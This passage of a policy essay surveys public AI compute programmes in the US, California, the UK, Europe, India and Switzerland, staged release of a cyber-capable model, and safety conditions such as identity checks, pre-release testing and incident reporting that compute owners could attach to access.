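The American programme began as a pilot that linked researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent, Government Executive (2026) reports. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, says the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with a partner in Texas. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the new operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply the computers, run the website where researchers find them, and train users. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the grant-application company Granted AI, puts the award at $35 million and says three-page requests are decided monthly.

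NSF is also setting up regional computing hubs with state and local governments. Granted AI puts the budget for roughly ten hubs at about $100 million over five years, which is about the amount Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is due to reach per day.

A 2025 California law calls for a group of 14 academics, worker representatives, consumer advocates and technology experts to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and propose rules for who may use it. The cluster would preferably be within the University of California. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

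*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the resource's first stage cost £250 million and that the British government has promised more than £1 billion to expand it. The government has just published an evaluation of the early stages and other reviews that consider future demand. When it set up its AI safety institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to these machines. Priority access is a direct way for a public owner to use compute for safety, since it helps people who test models without placing conditions on those who build them. The American pilot did something similar by making safe and trustworthy AI a priority in its first round of awards.

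EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Union and participating countries, reviews companies' requests for compute according to their size. Requests for up to 5,000 chip-hours get a quick, simple check, those for up to 50,000 get a slightly longer one, and larger requests must compete. This helps newcomers, but 50,000 chip-hours would keep 4,000 chips busy for only half a day. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that national teams used European public computers to build models in Finnish, Swedish, Italian, Norwegian and other languages, and that sharing the compute so widely left none of them with enough for a frontier model. Europeans are now putting more effort into joint projects that cover many languages.

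India's government instead invited private companies to offer chips and pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for approved users. This subsidy lets it widen access without owning many machines, much as the American programme does by borrowing companies' equipment. The government gave one start-up, Sarvam, 4,096 H100s for six months to train a model in Indian languages. Concentrating compute gives one team a real chance but disappoints nearly everyone else who applied.

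### Apertus

The best example so far of a model from public compute is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. This resembles what the cooperatives did for farmers, because commercial developers have little reason to serve speakers of small languages well.

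The team published the finished model, earlier versions from during training, the code, and the methods for collecting and filtering the data. It excluded from the training data any websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to use them, even where older collections already contained the text. It tested the model for knowledge and reasoning in many languages, as well as bias, toxic language and responses to harmful requests.

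Outsiders can therefore check claims about Apertus, whereas they have to trust most companies' claims about their own models. Public ownership of the computer meant that no investor needed to earn the money back, but it did not guarantee this openness, since a government could keep a model secret.

Apertus is far from the frontier. Training the large version took about 6 million chip-hours, which Colossus 2 could supply in about four hours if its chips worked at the same speed. The Swiss team therefore never had to decide whether to publish a model with dangerous new abilities. Publication also can't be undone. The team recommends that anyone running the model download an updated filter every six months to remove personal data, but it can't enforce this.

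A free model can also be hard to use. Tan and colleagues point out that someone has to pay for the machines that run it, and they want governments to cover this cost as well as training. Tan's organisation, the Public AI Network, has an interest in the question because it offers public access to Apertus. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), also recommends a plan for public-interest compute that covers building, adapting and running models. It notes that no AI system has yet met the international standard for digital public goods, which are open tools that serve development.

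### Access for people who check models and people who misuse them

Outside researchers find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not mention. But a developer that lets them use a model only through its own website can watch what they do and withdraw their access. Tan and colleagues add that these researchers often can't tell whether they are testing the same version that customers get. Publishing the whole model removes both obstacles.

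Publishing a model also lets anyone remove its safeguards. According to Tan and colleagues, open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because testing and monitoring need steady funding that volunteers rarely have. They see this as a reason for public funding rather than secrecy. More money would pay for better testing before release, but it would not stop someone from retraining a published model to help with attacks. Stinckwich and colleagues report the same worry and treat openness as a matter of degree.

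A developer can keep control of a model by running it itself and blocking dangerous requests, but it will also block some legitimate ones by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests about computer security come from attackers, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It would stop 950 attackers' requests and nearly 20,000 honest ones, or about 21 honest requests for each malicious one. An owner that knew who its users were could exempt trusted ones from the filter.

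### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave only selected organisations access, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

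Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though some people had suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. If other developers kept to the trend, the restriction could have given defenders a lead of several months at most.

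A cooperative with a strict rule of equal access could not have staged a release this way. Suppose attacks would cost each member an average of $60 if the cooperative released such a model to everyone at once. If it first gave the model to a few organisations that maintain important software, they would repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each week, reducing the expected damage by the same proportion. Each week of waiting would cost every other member $2 in lost use.

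The first week of waiting then saves $12 a member, the second $9.60, and the ninth just over $2. The tenth would save only $1.61, less than the $2 that each week of waiting costs, so the members do best by waiting nine weeks. But if everyone must get the model at the same time, no outside organisation can use it to make repairs before then, and waiting would save nothing. Under equal access, the members could only choose between releasing the model immediately and never releasing it, unless the cooperative's own staff did the repairs.

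The duty to serve is usually less strict than this. An electric utility can refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring, and can put customers in different classes if it has a good reason. A cooperative could argue that a hospital's security team and an anonymous customer belong in different classes. Anthropic now separates customers in roughly this way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos.

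A customer's intentions, though, are much harder to check than wiring, and whoever judges them has the kind of discretion that Delta's directors had over rates. They could favour large companies they already knew, while a small clinic or a foreign university might wait longer without learning why. Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos, and the organisations it left out had no vote. Members of a cooperative would have a vote, but most would be waiting for access themselves, so they might reject a delay that was good for them. A public owner would have to defend its choices to politicians whose constituents were also waiting.

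Any of these owners could limit its discretion by publishing its criteria in advance, giving reasons for refusals, letting applicants appeal to someone outside the organisation, and setting a date when the restriction ends unless the board renews it.

### Conditions a compute owner could set

A compute owner that does not build models must decide whether to give a developer access to its machines before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. It can write safety conditions into the allocation, and the developer will follow them to the extent that it needs those machines.

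| Condition | What it would do | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Make it harder to train or run a harmful model anonymously | Routine in public programmes, mainly to confirm that applicants are eligible |
| Testing before release | Find dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back | No public programme in the earlier table appears to require it |
| Incident reports | Warn other users and the public about accidents and near misses | California requires them from frontier developers by law, but no programme appears to require them for harm caused by models |

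EuroHPC's application includes questions about ethics, and most public programmes ask users what they achieved. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend making further funding depend on regular reports of results. An owner could also require those reports to include accidents and failed safety tests, which would add little work.

The California law that provides for CalCompute also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, wherever their machines are. The rule covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about fifteen times as many as Apertus needed. Most models trained on today's public computers therefore fall outside it, and a programme that wanted reports about them would have to make reporting a condition of access.

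Owners also need a way to detect violations. A data centre can easily record how many chips a customer used and for how long. Those records are enough to spot a very large training run, but not to tell what the model is for. Checking that would mean looking at the developer's data or code, which a developer would be reluctant to show to a cooperative that included its competitors. Developers would more readily accept an outside inspector who reported only whether they had kept the rules.

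Penalties work better if the owner is willing to use them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, and found that the lasting ones tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. Garrido-Merchán applies this principle to shared AI resources. A compute owner whose only penalty is eviction may overlook a skipped test to keep the rent. If it could start with a public warning, then move the developer down the queue, then cut its allocation, it could respond to small violations without losing a customer. Ostrom also found that the monitors in these systems were users themselves or answered to the users. That works for a fishery because overfishing hurts the other fishers, but AI can harm people who don't use the compute, and they would need their own inspectors.

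Public programmes could introduce all three conditions fairly easily, because they charge little or nothing and their users would find the alternatives expensive. But most of those users are students, researchers and small companies, who are the least able to train a dangerous frontier model, while OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid the conditions by not applying.
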